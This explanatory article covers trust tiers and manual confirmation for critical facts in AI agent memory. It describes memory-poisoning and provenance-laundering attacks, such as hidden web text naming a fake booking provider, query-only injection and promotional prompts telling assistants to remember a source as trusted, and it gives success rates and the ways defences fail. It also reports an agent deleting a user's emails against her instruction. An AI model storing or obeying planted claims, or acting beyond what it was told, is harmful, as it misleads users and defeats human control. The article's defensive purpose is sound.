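# Manual confirmation and trust tiers for changing critical facts in an automated knowledge base

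## Why a self-updating knowledge base needs facts it cannot change alone

A knowledge base is a lasting store of facts that a computer system consults and updates, such as a company's file of supplier details or the long-term memory of an AI agent (a program built around a language model that can use tools such as email or a web browser). In an automated knowledge base, software reads whatever comes in and rewrites the stored facts to match, often with nobody watching. Manual confirmation and trust tiers limit what that software can change on its own. Manual confirmation requires a person to approve certain changes before they take effect. Trust tiers rank the sources of information, so that a claim from a low-ranked source cannot alter a fact that a lot depends on.

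A self-updating knowledge base reads material, extracts a claim from it, stores the claim, and uses it later, perhaps weeks afterwards and for an unrelated task. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides the life of an agent's memory into writing, storing, retrieving and executing, plus phases for sharing and removing memories. The gap between writing a claim and using it makes errors hard to catch. By the time the system acts on the claim, the original email or web page is usually out of view, and the claim looks like every other entry in the database.

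A company might use a purchasing agent that reads email, invoices and web pages and keeps a store of supplier facts, such as addresses, contacts, prices, delivery times and bank accounts. The agent proposes 2,000 changes a day based on what it reads. Then someone emails in the name of a long-standing supplier to say that the supplier has changed banks and future payments should go to a new account number.

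The simplest rule for handling such a message is to replace the old claim with the newest one. This works well for most of the 2,000 changes, because suppliers move, contacts leave and prices go up, and a store full of old values would soon be useless. If a new delivery time is wrong, someone notices when the goods come late, and a later message corrects it. But if the email overwrites a bank account number with a wrong one, the next payment run sends money to whoever controls the new account, and no one notices until the real supplier asks where the money is. Recency is also no evidence that the new number is correct, because a fraudster can always send the latest message.

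This email can illustrate the terms used to describe a safer arrangement. The program or model that turns the email into a proposed change is the *writer*. The account number is a *critical fact*, meaning that someone has tagged it so that the ordinary automatic route cannot change it. Each source has a *trust tier*, a rank that limits what its claims may change or justify. An unsigned email, for example, might rank well below a signed contract. *Provenance* is the record of where a stored fact came from and how it was transformed, such as from a scanned invoice through text recognition to a summary.

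The *write gate* sits between the writer and the store and accepts, holds or quarantines each proposed change. A *hold* keeps the old number in force until a person decides on the new one. *Quarantine* sets the proposal aside as presumed bad unless someone releases it. *Confirmation* is an authorised person's recorded decision to allow a specific change. A *false hold* is a correct change that the gate delays or refuses, such as the new number if the supplier really has changed banks.

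### False claims that someone plants

*Memory poisoning* means getting false or harmful content stored in a system so that it affects the system's later behaviour. Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, an article from the security company Forcepoint, gives an invented example. An attacker puts up a web page about travel disruption and hides a sentence near the bottom, where human visitors won't see it, naming "ABC Travel Support" as the official emergency booking provider. A company's assistant visits the page through a browser tool, which reduces everything on it, visible and hidden, to plain text, and the assistant stores the sentence as a useful fact. A month later, an employee with a cancelled flight asks what to do, and the assistant recommends the attacker's firm.

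Faizan proposes storing each memory with its source, the type of source and whether the user has confirmed it, and adding up a risk score from several signals. A phrase such as "from now on" adds 30 points, as does a domain or vendor new to the organisation. A contradiction with something already in the store adds 40, and the software keeps the old entry unchanged and holds the new one until the user confirms it. Any change to banking details, payment instructions or vendor information adds another 20, whatever the source. The supplier's email would therefore score 60 points just for contradicting the store and changing banking details, however innocent its wording and whether or not the supplier had really changed banks.

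Nobody has measured how well this proposal works. Faizan calls the accompanying code a concept, and it does not include the hold. The code saves the planted claim and scores it only when a question comes in. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* objects that scoring makes poisoning harder but doesn't change how an agent treats whatever gets through. That is a good reason to put the hold before storage.

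In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested an attack called MINJA on agents whose users all share one memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who has no direct access to that memory but asks questions that lead the agent to generate and store misleading records. In one medical version, the planted records lead the agent to answer a question about one patient with another patient's data. The average injection success rate was above 95% in each of six combinations of agent, model and dataset. The planted records then produced the intended wrong reasoning in 76.8% of later test questions on average. This rate ranged from 57.0% on one set of hospital records to 98.9% for a shopping agent, and only three of the six settings passed 70%.

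Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, objected that these conditions were idealised because memory held little legitimate content to compete with the planted records. They ran the attack on a hospital-records agent using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and it succeeded 62% of the time when memory was empty. With six legitimate entries in memory, two about the targeted patient, success fell to 6.67%. It rose back to 38% when the agent retrieved ten memories per question instead of three. The experiment was small (one pair of patients, 50 attack prompts), and it is an extrapolation to suggest that a real hospital system with millions of records would be much safer still.

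The original results partly support the objection. Dong and colleagues found that the attack's success rate on one hospital dataset fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of harmless queries rose from 25 to 100. The rate stayed above 80% throughout on a second hospital dataset and on the shopping task.

Legitimate records protect these agents by keeping planted records out of the few that the agents retrieve, or by outweighing any that are retrieved. The purchasing company gets little of this protection because its supplier file holds only one current account number per supplier. Under the newest-wins rule, a single accepted write removes the record that would have contradicted it.

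### Errors that nobody intends

In February 2026 an agent called OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails from the main inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs (TechBriefly, 2026). She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". It had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. She could not stop the deletions from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted the agent.

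Yue attributed the incident to context compaction, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The larger inbox had filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can work on at once, so the software condensed the earlier text to make room and lost her instruction. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) gives the same account, citing The San Francisco Standard. The public versions seem to rest on Yue's own description, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails.

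The lost instruction sat in the agent's working text and not in a long-term store, so this was not, strictly, a corrupted knowledge base. But writers condense too. Lin and colleagues point out that a summariser with every right to edit a record can turn a tentative claim into an apparent fact, and they describe an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which stored notes sometimes put a user's claim more confidently than the user had. *Laundering* is the name for any rewrite that makes a claim look better supported or more authorised than its source allows. (Permissions can suffer the same fate, as Cerruti and colleagues found when agents' memories came to record approvals that nobody had given.)

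In the purchasing company, this could happen without an attack. A clerk writes that the supplier may be moving to another bank and that she will check. The writer condenses this to "supplier has changed banks". When the next invoice carries a mistyped account number, the writer records it as the new account. The store now holds a wrong number, which looks plausible because of the earlier entry.

A rule like "ask before changing bank details" therefore belongs in code that runs regardless of what the latest summary contains, not only in text that a model rewrites.

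### How much of this has happened outside research

Microsoft (2026) provides the best public count of real attempts to plant something in an AI assistant's memory. Over 60 days, its security researchers found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in links that passed through email traffic. The companies had hidden the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as, for instance, a trusted source. The researchers found only real businesses promoting themselves, and no criminals. The count covers attempts, and the researchers report that their effect varied between assistants and over time.

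Most of Microsoft's published examples are requests to trust a source rather than to store a false fact. These are more worrying for a system built on trust tiers, because a source that gains a high tier this way can then change many facts. The list of tiers therefore needs as much protection as the account numbers.

Reported criminal use of memory poisoning was still rare in late 2026. In November, O'Flaherty (2026) wrote in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers were not yet using the technique broadly, and David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia told her that the demonstrations came mainly from researchers. One of these is MemoryTrap, which no longer works but could corrupt the memory of the coding agent Claude Code. The Cisco researcher Idan Habler discusses it in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*.

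A bank account number is worth protecting because a single loss can be large, honest errors happen, and a false email about bank details needs no hidden text or special technique. Known memory attacks are not common enough to justify the protection on their own.

### Guarding the fact, the act and the words

Yue had asked the agent to stop before doing anything, which is a gate on actions. Many companies have a similar gate for payments, with a person signing off on each one above a certain amount. Such a gate is useful, but it depends on the stored facts being correct. The person approving a payment will often compare the account number with the supplier file, and if the false number is already in the file, the two will match. Cerruti and colleagues conclude from their experiments that a safeguard "has to reach the memory itself". A gate on writes to the memory does not depend on a gate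 on actions, but it cannot replace one, because an agent with a perfect supplier file can still pay an invoice twice.

Filtering incoming text for suspicious wording is another defence, but it has worked poorly so far. When Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o screen queries with an instruction written for the medical attack, it caught 131 of 135 malicious queries on one hospital dataset but none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. With a general instruction to flag any possible risk, it caught 53 of the 135 shopping queries, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on the hospital dataset.

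Sunil and colleagues combined a model's judgement with fixed checks to give each candidate memory a trust score. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, the defence admitted 82 entries with the highest possible score, and 54 of them were poisoned. With GPT-4o-mini, the same defence rejected all 23 candidates that reached it, which kept out poisoned entries but left the memory empty.

An honest version of the supplier's email and a fraudulent one can be identical except for the account number. They differ in who sent the message and whether the supplier confirms it when contacted through a channel the company already had. A filter may reduce the number of messages to check, but it cannot establish either of these facts, however high its detection rate.

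### The design, and what it asks in return

The writer may propose changes to a short list of critical facts, but the old value stays in force until the write gate has a good enough source and, when the stakes are high enough, a person's confirmation.

Manual confirmation makes a system meant to run unattended wait for a person. At two minutes each, reviewing all 2,000 daily changes would take about 67 hours of work a day, so people can review only a small share, and the company has to choose which. While a supplier's genuine change of bank awaits review, the company may be paying into an account that the supplier has closed. Manual confirmation also protects any errors already in the knowledge base when someone turns it on. If the account number was already wrong, the email that would correct it goes into the same queue as the fraudulent ones.

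## Choosing which facts are critical

The purchasing company has to decide in advance which facts deserve its reviewers' time. It is easier to do this for kinds of fact, such as every supplier's bank account number, than for individual values. For each field in the supplier file, the company asks four questions:

- How much harm does a wrong value do?
- Can the company undo that harm?
- How many other facts and actions depend on the value?
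- How often does the value legitimately change?

The first two answers, harm and undoing, can be scores from 0 to 3. A harm score of 0 means a nuisance, and 3 means a loss large enough to worry the finance director. An undoing score of 0 means ordinary business corrects the error, and 3 means the loss is usually permanent. The third answer is a percentage called reach, and the fourth is a rate, such as once a year.

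A simple rule is to tag a field as critical if its harm and undoing scores add up to at least 4, or if its harm score is at least 2 and at least half of what the agent does depends on it. A dangerous fact that changes every week is still dangerous, so the rate of change affects only how narrow the tag must be to keep routine changes out of the queue. These cut-offs are invented, so a company should first try them on fields where the answer is obvious, such as bank accounts, which any correct rule would tag as critical.

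### Reach

*Reach* is the share of downstream items that depend on a fact, directly or through other items. A downstream item is anything that the agent works out or does with the help of the store, such as a price calculation or a payment. To compute a fact's reach, start at the fact, follow every dependency forward, count each item once and divide by the total number of items. This small graph for the purchasing agent has ten:

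| Downstream item | What it uses directly |
|---|---|
| Net price | Discount rate |
| Supplier ranking | Net price |
| Spending forecast | Net price |
| Purchase order | Net price, supplier ranking, delivery address |
| Delivery booking | Purchase order, opening hours |
| Invoice check | Purchase order |
| Payment approval | Invoice check, payment approver |
| Payment | Payment approval, bank account |
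| Payment notice | Payment, contact name |
| Routine phone query | Contact name, opening hours |

A wrong discount rate makes the net price wrong, which affects the supplier ranking, the forecast and the purchase order. The purchase order feeds the delivery booking and the invoice check, and the invoice check leads to the approval, the payment and the payment notice. The discount rate therefore affects nine of the ten items, a reach of 90%. The bank account feeds only the payment and the payment notice, so its reach is 20%.

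| Fact | Harm | Undoing | Reach | Usual rate of change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | 3 | 3 | 20% | Every few years | Tag |
| Payment approver | 3 | 2 | 30% | Once a year | Tag |
| Delivery address | 2 | 2 | 60% | Every few years | Tag |
| Discount rate | 2 | 1 | 90% | Every month | Tag large changes only |
| Contact name | 1 | 0 | 20% | Once a year | Leave open |
| Opening hours | 0 | 0 | 20% | Twice a year | Leave open |

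Reach helps the company find facts whose errors spread, but it is a poor measure of how bad those errors are. The bank account and the opening hours have the same reach because a payment and a phone call each count as one item. The company could weight each item by the money at stake, but those weights would duplicate the harm score.

The payment approver is the employee who signs off on payments to the supplier. Anyone who can change who is listed as the approver can choose someone friendly to them, and correcting the entry later doesn't recover payments that person has already approved. If the delivery address is wrong, goods go to a stranger, and the company may get only some of them back.

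The discount rate is the hardest case. Errors in it spread almost everywhere, but a supplier can usually refund an overcharge. Holding every monthly change would slow purchasing for little benefit, so the gate holds only changes of more than, say, five percentage points. The gate has to measure each change from the last value a person confirmed. Otherwise a series of small changes could move the rate a long way without triggering a hold.

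Wrong opening hours can lead to a wasted phone call, and a wrong contact name to the wrong greeting in an email, but a wrong phone number for the contact can enable fraud. If the company calls that number to check a new bank account, someone who has already changed the number can answer and confirm the fraudulent account. The number therefore needs to be tagged as critical, even though the graph doesn't show this, because it covers only what the agent does and not how people check it.

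### How Wikipedia and Wikidata choose

Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, but it restricts who can edit some pages. *Protection from Evil and Good* (Ruprechter, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2023) reports that less than 1% of English Wikipedia's pages are protected at any time, but that protected articles received about 15% of all views in 2022.

Under Wikipedia's protection policy, semi-protection blocks edits from accounts that are less than four days old or have fewer than ten edits. Extended confirmed protection, which covers 17,005 pages by the policy's count, requires an account at least 30 days old with at least 500 edits. Template protection allows edits only from administrators and editors with a special right, and full protection allows them only from administrators. Under pending changes protection, a newcomer can edit the page, but most readers see the last accepted version until a reviewer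 approves the edit, typically within several hours.

Wikipedia's policy generally forbids protecting ordinary articles before any trouble has occurred, but templates, which are pieces of content that many pages display, are protected in advance. According to the site's high-risk templates guideline, a bot semi-protects templates with more than 250 uses, applies extended confirmed protection above 2,500 and template protection above 5,000. Editors often revert template vandalism within a minute, but saved copies of pages can show it for much longer. Some templates also paste their text permanently into each page, so correcting the template later doesn't fix those pages. Similarly, correcting an account number doesn't bring back money already sent, so the company should tag bank accounts as critical before anyone attacks them.

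Wikidata is a shared database that supplies facts to Wikipedia's many language editions. Editors of the Russian edition once found that "Russia" had turned into "mainkra" in thousands of articles, according to a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, the projects' task tracker. Someone reverted the change within an hour, but slow updates left it visible to many readers. Under a rule in place since 2019, described in another Phabricator task, editors semi-protect any item that 500 or more pages use and lift the protection when an item falls below that number. They keep the list of vulnerable items private, which makes sense because it would show vandals what to target. An undated query returned 48,097 items under indefinite semi-protection, including items protected for other reasons.

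Wikidata's protection covers a whole item. A contributor complained on Wikimedia Phabricator that this can stop newcomers from adding links to new articles, and that when someone moves or deletes a Wikipedia page, the matching Wikidata link may not be updated. Others have proposed protecting individual kinds of statement instead. The purchasing company can avoid the problem by tagging only the account number as critical, rather than the supplier's whole record, so that new opening hours don't have to wait for the same confirmation as new bank details.

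Protection can also do harm. Ruprechter and colleagues compared articles that administrators protected on request with similar articles they declined to protect. High-quality articles benefited from protection, but low-quality ones got worse relative to the unprotected articles, apparently because protection kept out improvements. The study scored quality automatically from structure and text, which is not the same as checking whether a stored number is correct. Still, a company would do well to check its critical values before locking them.

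### Categories, counts and models

Tagging by category means listing the critical fields, as in the table above. The list is predictable, staff can read it, and the text of an incoming email can't change it. But it misses critical facts recorded in unexpected places. A free-text note reading "pay this supplier through its parent company" is a payment instruction, even if it is in a field called "comments".

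Computed reach can find important facts that nobody thought to list, and it can follow changes in how the company uses them. Its accuracy depends on the map of where each fact is used. Johnson (2020) explains in *Analyzing Wikidata Transclusion on English Wikipedia* that Wikidata's usage table records everything the software requests when it builds a page, which is more than the page displays. A company's map can also miss uses, such as an employee copying account numbers into a spreadsheet. Speed is another limit. A developer on Wikimedia Phabricator suspected that counting a template's uses while an edit waits to be saved would be too slow, and preferred a scheduled bot. With a scheduled count, a fact that suddenly becomes important stays unprotected until the next run.

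A language model can recognise the payment instruction in the comments field. But its input may include text written by an attacker, and it may classify the same fact differently on different days. Models that learn from past behaviour can also overlook critical facts that have caused no trouble yet. Ruprechter and colleagues describe a classifier by Spezzano and colleagues that predicts which Wikipedia pages need protection. Its most important signals were how quickly edits followed one another, how many were anonymous, and the article's topic. The first two detect trouble that has already started, and would miss a bank account that has not changed for six years. Mem0, a company that makes memory software for agents, advises developers to start with at most two or three categories, saying that more make automatic tagging less accurate, though it gives no figures.

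The category list is the best basis for choosing critical facts, because it is easy to name the facts in a supplier file that would do the most damage if wrong. A weekly reach count can help identify facts to add. A model can tag a fact as critical temporarily, with the tag lapsing after a few days unless a person keeps it, but the model should never be able to remove a tag.

### Read-only entries and the ways around them

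Several products already let developers lock parts of an agent's memory. Letta, a platform for building agents, divides memory into blocks of text. According to Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)*, developers can stop an agent from updating a block by setting its `read_only` field to true, but other programs with access to Letta's interface can still overwrite, detach or delete the block. Mem0's *Add Memories* describes an `immutable` flag that excludes an entry from later updates and from consolidation, the merging of stored entries.

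Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends protecting areas of memory instead of single entries. Memory is divided into namespaces, which work like folders, and each agent has an access policy that lists the ones it may read or write. The purchasing company could put its critical facts in a namespace that the agent can read but not write. The access system enforces the policy outside the model, so an email that persuades the model can't change the policy. In Cortex Memory, by contrast, an "immutable" store keeps earlier versions of an entry, and the maker's example saves a second version under the same identifier. That helps with recovery but doesn't prevent a bad change from taking effect.

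A lock on editing leaves other ways to change what the agent believes, such as deletion. Mem0's *Keep Memories Accurate with Update* tells developers to change an immutable memory by deleting it and adding it again, so a writer that can do both can replace a protected account number. The write gate should treat deleting a critical fact as changing it. Wikipedia has a separate creation protection that stops people from recreating pages administrators have deleted.

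Expiry has much the same effect as deletion. Mem0's *Memory Expiration* explains how to set an end date on an existing memory. After that date, searches skip the memory, though the record stays in storage. The guide lists no exception for immutable memories. Setting an end date on a critical fact should require the same confirmation as changing its value, and when a genuine end date arrives, the system should flag the fact for review instead of silently dropping it from searches.

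An agent may use a conflicting entry even if the original is unchanged. Mem0's current process for storing memories only adds entries, so the memory can hold both an immutable account number and a newer, different one. The agent may then use whichever its search ranks first. An optional Mem0 feature ranks memories by how recently they were used, which could favour the newer entry. The safest remedy is to allow only one current account number per supplier and have the payment software read that field directly instead of searching the memory.

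Renaming creates a similar problem. A writer might leave a supplier's "Ltd" record unchanged and create a second record under "Limited" with a new account number. On Wikipedia, only administrators can rename a fully protected page. Mem0 had a related bug, according to its release notes. Before version 2.0.13, extra data in an update could overwrite the identifiers that show whose memory an entry is, and so move the entry to a different customer. Version 2.0.16 closed a similar gap for new entries. The company should give each supplier a permanent internal number and hold any change that merges suppliers, renames one or creates a likely duplicate.

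The tags and the thresholds behind them also need protection from the writer. Only administrators can change the thresholds of Wikipedia's template bot, according to Wikipedia's *User:MusikBot II/TemplateProtector*. Adding tags can also do damage. Wikipedia's protection policy describes an automatic form of semi-protection that once spread from a page to everything displayed on it. Wikipedia switched this off in 2007 after users noticed that non-administrators could lock any page by inserting it into a protected one. A writer with unlimited power to add tags could similarly freeze an honest supplier's details, which is another reason to make a model's tags temporary.

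Someone with direct access to the database could bypass all these rules. AWS suggests storing a cryptographic signature with each sensitive record and checking it whenever the agent reads the record. This check detects changes made after the record was signed, but not values that were already false when it was signed.

### Signs of too many tags or too few

If the company tagged every field, all 2,000 daily changes would go to reviewers, who would approve them in batches without reading them. Buyers would find last month's prices in the file and start keeping their own spreadsheets. There are probably too many tags if reviewers approve a kind of change within seconds and a mistake in it would do little harm. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove this, since most bank changes are genuine as well.

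When a company tags too few facts as critical, the system seems to work well at first because the queue is short, updates arrive quickly and nobody complains. The errors surface in other departments, as payments that accountants have to chase or goods delivered to an old warehouse. The company can catch this by recording, for every error it corrects, which field was wrong and whether it was tagged. Because this record covers fields individually, it will still miss harm caused by several untagged facts in combination.

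Tags also tend to stay in place after the reason for them has gone. Most of the temporary protections that Ruprechter and colleagues studied lasted a week or less, but the 17,004 still active in March 2023 had a median length of 1,003 days. Wikidata's rule of lifting protection when an item falls below 500 uses is worth copying. The company could give every tag a review date and keep the protection in force until a person has reviewed the tag.

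## Ranking sources into trust tiers and keeping the labels accurate

Tagging the account number as critical prevents ordinary automatic updates from changing it, but the gate still needs a rule for how much to trust each source behind a proposed change. Kenneth Biba, a researcher at the MITRE Corporation, addressed this problem in computer security in the 1970s. He proposed giving every program and piece of data an integrity level, and barring programs from writing to data above their own level. In the strict version, programs also can't read data below their level, because it could corrupt what they later write.

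A purchasing agent can't follow the strict version because its job is to read messages from strangers and update the supplier file. Biba also described a looser variant, the low-water-mark policy, which lets a program read anything but lowers its level to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. Once the agent opens a web page, it drops to the web page's level and can't write to critical facts for the rest of the session, even if it next reads a contract that the company signed. This is safe, but a busy agent would drop to the lowest level within minutes of starting work each day.

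The company can avoid this by attaching the level to each claim instead of to the agent. A claim from the web page then has the web page's level, and the contract's terms keep the contract's level.

### Six tiers and the least-authority rule

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, take this approach with the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF), software that sits between an agent, its memory and its tools. It ranks sources in six tiers, shown here with invented examples from the purchasing company:

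| Tier, lowest first | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Anything with no recorded origin | An account number from an old import |
| External | Emails, web pages and other outside content | The email about the new bank |
| Trusted tool | Output of an authenticated tool | A stock count from the warehouse system |
| User history | What the user said or did earlier | A buyer's note that mornings suit the supplier |
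| User-confirmed | What a person approved, with a record of it | The account number that finance approved last year |
| System | The platform's own settings | The rule that account numbers are critical |

In the version Xu and colleagues tested, a search needs only external support, and opening a saved workflow needs user history. Sending an email, deleting a file, buying something or changing a password needs user-confirmed support. External and trusted tool carry the same permissions under this policy, as do user-confirmed and system, so the six tiers amount to four levels of permission. PPMF checks these permissions just before the agent uses a tool. The purchasing company would run the same check earlier, at the write gate, and treat a change to a critical fact like a purchase.

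The order ranks sources by permission, not accuracy. A buyer's old remark outranks a new answer from the accounting system, even though the system is more likely to be right.

PPMF's central rule is that a claim has no more authority than the least authoritative source supporting it. The software applies it in steps:

1. Pick out each claim that an action could depend on, such as an account number.
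2. Find the sources that support the claim, using stored links where they exist and otherwise matching details such as names and account numbers. If the match is ambiguous, keep every candidate.
3. Look up each source's tier in the platform's records, ignoring anything the text says about its own origin.
4. Give the claim the lowest of those tiers.
5. Raise it only if a recorded confirmation covers the same person, target, type of risk and scope.

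Suppose the agent reads the supplier's contract and the email about the new bank, then writes this summary: "Under the signed contract, we pay the supplier within 30 days, to the account ending 4471." The 30-day term comes only from the contract, whose terms a manager approved by signing it, so it stays user-confirmed. The account number comes only from the email, an external source, so it is labeled external and can't replace the old number, even though the summary makes it look like part of the contract. If the software can't tell which document the number came from, it treats both as sources and still labels the number external.

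Suppose a finance clerk phones the supplier on a number already on file and approves the new account. The confirmation record names the person the agent acts for, the supplier and account, the type of action (payments) and any limits, such as an expiry date or a maximum amount. It raises account 4471 to user-confirmed for those payments, but doesn't change the tier of a different account number that arrives an hour later. Xu and colleagues tested only yes-or-no confirmations, so their results don't show how well these narrower limits work.

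The rule can lower a fact's tier even when its sources agree. If a stranger emails the company the supplier's correct, existing account number, the number's tier drops to external because one of its sources is now external. A recorded confirmation restores the tier, so the company needs one for every existing account number before it turns the gate on.

The rule also depends on knowing which text supports which claim. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MEMIR, a format in which every stored claim must point to the passage it came from. MEMIR is meant to improve answers about long conversations, and it averaged 48.3 points on one benchmark, compared with 40.7 for the next best system. A language model still writes the claims and picks out the details, so a claim can point to a real passage and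 misstate it.

### How a claim loses its source

Laundering, in which a rewrite makes a claim look better supported than it is, can defeat any ranking of sources. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three routes. An agent may summarise an outside message so that it looks like the agent's own note. A trusted tool may return text that an attacker wrote, as when the company's invoice scanner accurately reads a fraudulent invoice. An attacker may also plant the same claim in several places so that it seems to have independent support.

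Xu and colleagues measured the first route with pairs of tasks. In the first task, an agent reads outside content and a language model condenses it into a memory. In the second, the agent retrieves that memory and may take a high-risk action that the user never requested. In one example, a web page suggests resuming a certain workflow, and the memory records that workflow as the user's own.

When Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote the memories, the attack succeeded in 93.3% of 30 constructed malicious cases. Across six models, the rate on these cases ranged from 26.7% to 100%. On cases built from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agent tasks involving banking, travel and office tools, attacks succeeded less often, between 5% and 49% of the time. But in 95.8% to 100% of the malicious cases, the models recorded outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something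 already approved. For a knowledge base, this mislabelling is more worrying than the attack success rate, because a mislabelled claim that does no harm today stays in the store.

The researchers then removed parts of PPMF to see which ones mattered. With memories written by the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, 86.7% of attacks on the constructed cases succeeded without a defence. Searching the finished summaries for signs of their source left this rate unchanged, because the summaries no longer contained any. When the model mentioned sources in its summaries but no gate enforced them, the rate was 96.7%. A gate without reliable provenance stopped every attack but blocked every legitimate action the user had confirmed. The full system and a simpler filter that used the preserved provenance both stopped every attack and blocked no confirmed action, so these cases don't show that the full gate adds much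 once the labels are good.

With its labels intact, PPMF let through no unauthorised high-risk action in any of the reported tests. One set had 629 malicious cases built from recorded agent runs, and zero failures there is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.5% on cases like these. The result is largely due to the design, because high-risk actions needed a confirmation record, the malicious cases had none, and the attacker could not create one. The result therefore assumes that the platform labels sources and risks correctly, that the software links claims to the right sources, and that nobody has forged a confirmation or tricked a person into giving a real one.

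Some of these assumptions matter more than others. When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when they marked 10% of risky actions as read-only, 11.2% succeeded. No attacks succeeded when they relabelled 10% of outside sources as user history, because high-risk actions still needed a confirmation. Missing labels did not compromise safety, but with 20% of provenance records missing, PPMF blocked 18.6% of legitimate confirmed actions. The company should therefore guard its confirmation records most closely.

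### Hearsay that becomes a fact

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) studied what happens when memory software drops the doubt from a remark. Mem0, for example, took a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion and stored it as a flat statement that Alice had administrator clearance. In one test, Mem0 and a second product, LangMem, dropped the doubt from all ten remarks, while a store that kept the original wording preserved it in all ten.

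Kwon then gave this claim to agents that decide access requests, although Alice actually had only view access. When the memory entry listed her as an administrator without qualification, all five models wrongly granted 81% of the requests. Falsely attributing the claim to the "system of record" changed nothing, and attributing it to an unnamed user made a large difference for only one model. The claim's wording mattered much more than its stated source. When the entry listed her as "probably" an administrator, wrong grants fell to between 0% and 40%.

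This can happen without an attacker. In another test, Alice really had been promoted, but the memory software never received the later conversation in which she lost the role. The agent then wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. These were small, constructed tests (16 requests for each product), so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real company.

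The easy remedies did poorly. In the test with planted remarks, an "unverified" tag cut wrong grants from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. An instruction to distrust the memory made the agents refer every request to someone else, even when the memory was correct. A second source worked better. When they could check the memory against a staff directory, three models made no wrong grants and still decided every case themselves, though Kwon had made sure the directory was right.

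The supplier file should therefore keep "may be moving to another bank" as the clerk wrote it. Keeping the hedge protects against honest mistakes, but a fraudster can write confidently. The tier has to limit what the system can do with a claim, however confident the wording, and showing the model a label next to the text is too weak a safeguard.

In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's emails. OpenClaw reloads its memory files at the start of each session without marking which parts came from the user. The researchers planted a harmless convention in memory that finished documents should include a short risk review, and the agent followed it in 14 of 30 tasks. It never added the review when the planted text was absent or when the user's instruction overrode it. A stored policy against unrequested additions reduced the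 number to four, but someone had to think of that policy in advance.

Ma and colleagues draw three requirements from this:

- Memory must record each claim's authority level along with its content.
- A claim may gain authority only when trusted content corroborates it.
- Every component that reads the memory must obey the levels.

The ZoneClaw system keeps a fixed policy, trusted memory and untrusted memory in separate zones. One component reads outside content, another takes actions, and only a third may move a claim from untrusted to trusted memory. Successful attacks fell from 372 of 480 trials to 6, and the agent still completed the user's task in 458. The prototype separates the components by controlling what each one sees and which tools it has, which is weaker than separation by the operating system.

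The second requirement needs adjusting for bank accounts. A new account number always conflicts with the old one in trusted memory, so a consistency check would reject genuine changes along with fraudulent ones. Evidence for the new number has to come from outside that memory.

### Ordered tiers and numerical scores

Some defences give sources or memories numbers instead of named tiers. Faizan uses risk points, and MemSentry, another memory defence, uses trust values. Numbers allow finer distinctions. A supplier whose last forty messages were accurate can score higher than one the company has never heard of, whereas PPMF puts both in the external tier.

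Point scores let weak evidence add up. Suppose a change needs 60 points, and an email is worth 25, a matching web page 20 and a matching invoice 20. A fraudster who produces all three gets 65. Under ordered tiers, the three sources together would still rank as external. A company could avoid the problem by always using the lowest score, but the scores would then work as tiers.

Trust scores based on how a text reads can miss laundered claims. In Louck's tests on eight models, 84% of direct attacks succeeded without a defence, and scoring content for trustworthiness reduced that to zero. The scoring made no difference to attacks that used laundered claims, 68% of which succeeded with or without it. Louck's own system, TMA-NM, which ties authority to recorded origin, stopped both kinds of attack in these tests.

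In a smaller test with three models, Louck had a language model rate each memory's maliciousness from 0 to 100 and tried a range of cut-offs. No cut-off could separate the laundered text from the honest text, because both looked harmless. The strictest cut-off stopped all the laundered attacks but also blocked every legitimate action. At a setting that allowed every legitimate action, 25.9% of attacks succeeded.

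Lin and colleagues describe work by Karunanidhi in which heavier penalties for untrusted origins could restore accuracy but could also exclude legitimate evidence. Trust tiers also exclude legitimate evidence whenever an honest outside source is right. For critical facts, the company should use tiers to determine what a source may change and use scores only to sort the review queue.

A single ranking is too crude for a whole supplier file. The supplier is the best authority on its own opening hours, for example, so an ordinary email is good enough for those. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) lists which kinds of source may authorise each detail of an action. The recipient of a payment may come from a trusted bill or a new request by the user, but not from an outside to-do item. The purchasing company could likewise set a minimum tier for each field in the supplier file.

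### Why the platform has to set the label

The platform is the ordinary code around the model. It fetches mail, opens files and records button presses. It can identify a message as coming from the outside mailbox because it collected the message there. The model receives only text, and anyone can write "confirmed by finance" in an email.

Xu and colleagues had a model infer the source of a memory from its text. A strict version blocked every legitimate action, and a permissive one let 98.4% of attacks through. Models also mislabel things when there is no attacker. Cerruti and colleagues found that agents' memories contained approvals nobody had given.

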